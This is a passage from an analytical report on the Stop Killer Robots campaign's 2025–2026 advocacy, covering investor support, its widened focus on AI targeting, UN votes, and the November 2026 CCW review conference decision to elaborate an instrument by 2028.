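The campaign began working with investors before its wider remit was public. In mid-September 2025 it launched an investor statement with Etica Funds, an Italian company that manages ethical mutual funds. Its signatories ask governments to negotiate a treaty, ensure human control over force and prohibit machines that target people. By late October, 21 institutions with more than US$157 billion in combined assets had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Investor Statement on Autonomous Weapons launched at ICCR Conference in New York*. They included Banca Etica, Storebrand Asset Management and a congregation of Catholic sisters.

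The sum is the total that these institutions manage or administer, and the statement does not commit them to selling any shares. Many of the signatories specialise in ethical investment, and one signatory, Triodos Bank, already excludes all weapons from its portfolio. The statement would matter more if large mainstream funds signed it. Triodos Bank argues that investors find it hard to tell which companies contribute to autonomous weapons, because the same chips, software and robotics go into consumer products and weapons, and that a treaty would give investors a common standard. The bank's announcement quotes van Rooijen as calling investors' support "key in advancing our work".

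In February 2026 the campaign attended a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. The two previous summits, in The Hague and Seoul, had ended with documents that were not legally binding, and the campaign expected another. Elizabeth Minor, the campaign's Head of Policy, said that unenforceable guidelines were not enough and called for laws, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). She objected to any "weapon or military tool" that turns people into data in order to kill them, which extends the campaign's objection from weapons to software. Van Rooijen presumably agreed with Minor.

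The campaign went further in June and signed a joint statement on AI in warfare. Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop* names Access Now, a digital rights group, and Amnesty International as the leading organisations, joined by more than 200 other groups and individuals. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* (2026) lists the campaign as a signatory, but there is no sign that van Rooijen signed separately or helped write the text. The signatories ask states to stop using AI tools in military targeting and to disclose how they use AI in war, and ask companies to refuse contracts with armed forces that may be violating international law. They also reject the claim that AI is making war more precise or humane.

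### Does the wider remit blur the demand?

The June statement raises a difficulty for the campaign's treaty proposal, which assumes that people can keep meaningful control over some weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, such as missile defences. The statement says that meaningful human control over AI targeting technology is not possible at present. If both positions are taken literally, the campaign would allow a weapon that fires at an incoming missile without human approval, but oppose software that suggests a missile launcher as a target to an officer, who then decides whether to attack it.

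The two can be reconciled. The statement is mostly about targeting people, which the campaign also wants to ban for autonomous weapons, and a simple missile defence is easier to understand than a large language model. But an unsympathetic diplomat could use the contradiction to suggest that the campaign really wants to ban all military AI.

Governments had spent years trying to define an autonomous weapons system, and a demand that also covered databases and chatbots would have given them much more to argue about. In *When stigmatization does not work*, Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) criticised the campaign's first decade for what they call over-securitisation, roughly the overuse of threat and alarm to win support for a ban. They were writing before van Rooijen arrived, but a campaign that adds more dangers to its message could repeat the mistake. The campaign also has a small staff to cover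 a much larger subject.

In its treaty lobbying, the campaign has mostly kept autonomous weapons separate from other military uses of AI. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), its August briefing for governments, mentions the harm linked to military AI in Iran and Gaza but asks for negotiations only on autonomous weapons. States have also created a separate forum for discussing other military AI. In December 2025, 167 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026), and three days of informal talks followed in Geneva in June. The United States did not attend, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), prepared for those talks, Human Rights Watch joined the campaign's call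 for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions.

Because there are two UN processes, the campaign can ask for a treaty in one and restrictions on targeting software in the other, which seems the most sensible way to pursue both. The case for widening the remit looks stronger than the case against, because armies were already using decision-support systems on a large scale and a campaign for human control could hardly ignore them. There is no public evidence that the change won or lost the treaty any government's support.

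## The push for negotiations and the November 2026 decision

The campaign's main demand for 2026 was that the parties to the CCW start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons at their review conference in Geneva in November. After five days and most of a night, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be legally binding.

### Why the campaign aimed for November

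The timing came from the expert group's mandate. At the 2021 review conference, most states wanted to negotiate a treaty, but a few military powers objected, so the conference only asked the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (Human Rights Watch, 2021). In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be anything from a treaty to a political declaration, so states could work on the contents without first settling whether the result would bind them. Human Rights Watch (2024) pointed out that this was not a mandate to negotiate a new protocol.

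The group had to report to the next review conference at the end of 2026, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a statement on the mandate by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands. The mandate then ran out, so states would have to agree on something new, even if only more talks. This gave campaigners an occasion to demand negotiations.

By then states also had a draft to negotiate on. The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had compiled the rolling text from states' proposals and the group's earlier work, and introduced it in 2024. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and spent most of that time revising the text. In den Bosch thought it had moved delegations from political positioning to legal, military and technical detail, according to a machine transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference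 of the High Contracting Parties*. The text also let the campaign count how many states would negotiate on a particular document, which is a better test than general support for a treaty.

### Counting the supporters

In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the rolling text within the CCW. They considered the text, though unfinished, a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a page by Automated Decision Research, the campaign's research arm. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined them at the parties' annual meeting in November, bringing the total to 46, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). The group included states with a declared military interest in autonomous weapons. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted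 over 70 supporting states, 66 of them among the CCW's 128 parties.

In her message for the 2025 annual report, van Rooijen described a "majority of States" as ready for negotiations. By this count, the claim was wrong for that year, since 46 states are about a quarter of the UN's members and equal to little more than a third of the number of CCW parties. By August 2026 it was true of the CCW, where 66 parties made a narrow majority of 52%, but still not of the UN as a whole. She may have been using a looser measure, such as the campaign's count of 130 countries that have expressed support for a binding instrument, about two-thirds of UN members. Her wording does not distinguish between supporting a treaty in principle and agreeing to negotiate one on an existing text, which is a greater commitment.

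The November 2025 meeting was otherwise discouraging. It lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, and delegations skipped the general debate. States had struggled to find a country willing to chair it and had dropped the usual three-day agenda. Elizabeth Minor, the campaign's Head of Policy, saw this as part of a deliberate effort to undermine the convention.

### The votes in New York

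Support looked much larger at the UN General Assembly, which has considered a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, votes on the resolution in October or November. The full Assembly then votes to confirm the decision, usually in December.

| Year | In favour, First Committee | In favour, plenary |
|---|---:|---:|
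| 2023 | 164 | 152 |
| 2024 | 161 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156 | 164 |
| 2026 | 163 | No figure yet |

The committee figures come from Stop Killer Robots' news pages, including *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *Latest news*. Committee and plenary totals can differ because some delegations miss one of the votes. In 2024, for example, Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their support in plenary, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Few states oppose the resolution. In the 2024 plenary, three voted against it and 15 abstained, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported. In the October 2026 committee vote, five voted against and nine abstained, according to Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules* (2026), a digest of news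 coverage.

These majorities cannot bind the CCW, a separate treaty whose parties make their own decisions. A state outvoted 163 to five in New York can still block a CCW decision in Geneva.

Voting in favour also did not always mean supporting immediate negotiations. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the resolution did not reflect most states' wish to start negotiations urgently. The resolution also did not order another round of consultations like those in New York that May. Its cautious wording probably helps explain why so many governments could vote for it.

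### A weaker text in September

In its August 2026 briefing for governments, the campaign demanded "nothing less than negotiations". It wanted a mandate, limited to one year, to negotiate a protocol, and asked states to make sure the expert group's last session only strengthened the rolling text. The text did not include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the campaign wanted negotiators to add one.

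The session ended in the early hours of 5 September with a consensus report that Human Rights Watch (2026) called "significantly watered down", although a record number of states now supported negotiations. AFP reported that Van Rooijen accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Austria's delegate made a similar complaint at the preparatory meeting the following week, without naming anyone. The delegate said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

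In den Bosch, by contrast, called the agreed elements "a monumental result". They included a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on risk and accountability. The group recommended that the review conference endorse them and decide by consensus on its future work, which left the question of negotiations to the conference.

States remained far apart at the preparatory meeting. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and argued that more deliberation would not resolve the outstanding issues. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". Britain asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, but it did not call for a treaty. China supported developing rules within the convention and hoped for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

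### The conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres urged delegates from more than 120 states to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed launching negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, proposed a two-year mandate for a legally binding protocol.

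Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, speak. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) also described a dispute over observer rights. The conference cancelled some formal meetings and met informally instead, which got around the veto on the agenda but kept observers out. Campaigners presumably had to do much of their lobbying in the corridors.

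The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR, cited in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Along with Russia and Israel, it argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a protocol. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

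Løvold gives the most detailed account of the drafting. He works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the news agencies' reports match his account on the main points. The table follows his description of how the proposal changed.

| Time | Proposal under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
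| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then one without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

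By 2:00, treaty supporters had given up the text's guarantee of a binding treaty, but Russia still reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The final version dropped both terms.

The supporters could have refused and let the conference end without a decision. Brazil was one of the seven countries behind the original proposal, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, argued on Friday that such an outcome "would be terrible for the world" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters had softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Russia had the stronger negotiating position because it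 could accept ending without a decision more easily than they could.

### What the states adopted

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems over the next two years. The expert group will continue its work and report back in 2028. The decision neither mentions a legally binding instrument nor rules one out. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the conference left it to the expert group to recommend whether the document should have legal force. The parties would then have to adopt it as a protocol by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a treaty in 2028 as well.

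The new mandate goes somewhat further than the earlier ones. The 2021 mandate was to elaborate "possible measures", the 2023 mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, and the new one is to draft the instrument itself. Thöni told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". According to Thöni, the next step should be to work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. This sounds like the two-tier approach, although the final text omits "prohibitions and restrictions".

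The verb "negotiate" may matter less than the struggle over it suggests. In 2019, on a Russian initiative, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which led to a binding treaty in 2024. But that mandate specified a convention from the start, so losing "protocol" on Friday night was probably a bigger setback for the campaign than losing "negotiate" a few hours later.

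### "Watered-down" or a "significant achievement"

Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate" that failed to set out a clear path to a binding instrument, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Van Rooijen said that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", was already in use on the battlefield, and that delaying a binding instrument put civilians and humanity at risk. The campaign's wider remit includes AI used in targeting.

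Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, called the same decision a "significant achievement". She conceded that it could also be seen as falling short, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026, but said a binding instrument was still possible. Her office depends on states working through the UN, so she had reason to welcome an agreement that kept them talking. An unnamed diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

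Van Rooijen and Nakamitsu were using different standards. The conference failed the test the campaign had set in August, because it produced no negotiating mandate, no one-year limit and no commitment to binding rules. Nakamitsu could compare it with the complete collapse that had seemed possible on Friday. The campaign has no vote in the CCW, and it would be a mistake to blame van Rooijen for the result or to credit her with the earlier growth in declared support.

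### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

The campaign had wanted to look beyond the CCW long before this conference. In May 2023, before van Rooijen joined, it urged states in *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) to use bodies "capable of moving forward, rather than enduring repeated defeat at the CCW". Under her it was more flexible, arguing in November 2025 and again in August 2026 that starting negotiations mattered more than where they took place. It lobbied for a CCW mandate but told governments that willing states should go ahead even if others refused.

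After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would have to act elsewhere. Reuters reported that some former military officials also thought states should be prepared to consider a new process. Van Rooijen appears not to have said publicly since 21 November which route the campaign should now take.

One possibility is to use Article 8 of the convention, which lets a state or group of states send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a protocol. If a majority of the parties agree, the Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference, which any state can attend. The campaign put the threshold at 65 parties and had counted 66 that would negotiate on the rolling text, but some of those might not want to override Russia and the United States. It is also unclear whether the conference could adopt a protocol by majority vote,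 so opponents might attend and insist on consensus again.

The General Assembly could also launch negotiations by majority vote. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Or a group of governments could start its own process, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. Either route could produce a stronger treaty than the CCW would, perhaps including the ban on targeting people. The First Committee voted on its 2026 resolution before the review conference opened, so the next regular opportunity for an Assembly mandate is autumn 2027.

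The argument for keeping the talks in the CCW is that the major military powers take part in it. Britain regards it as "uniquely suited" to work on these weapons, with discussions grounded in international humanitarian law. In den Bosch values it as a place where states with different views on security deal with each other directly. Russia calls it the best possible platform and warns that talks elsewhere would be counterproductive. But Russia also has a veto there and sees no need for new rules, so its support for the CCW is little evidence that the talks will produce any.

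The argument for a separate process looks stronger after November. Staying in the CCW is worthwhile mainly if the military powers might eventually accept binding rules, and they gave little sign of that in Geneva. But it is less certain that enough governments would leave. Many that want a treaty made large concessions to keep the CCW process going. They have just agreed to two more years of it and may want to wait for the 2028 report.
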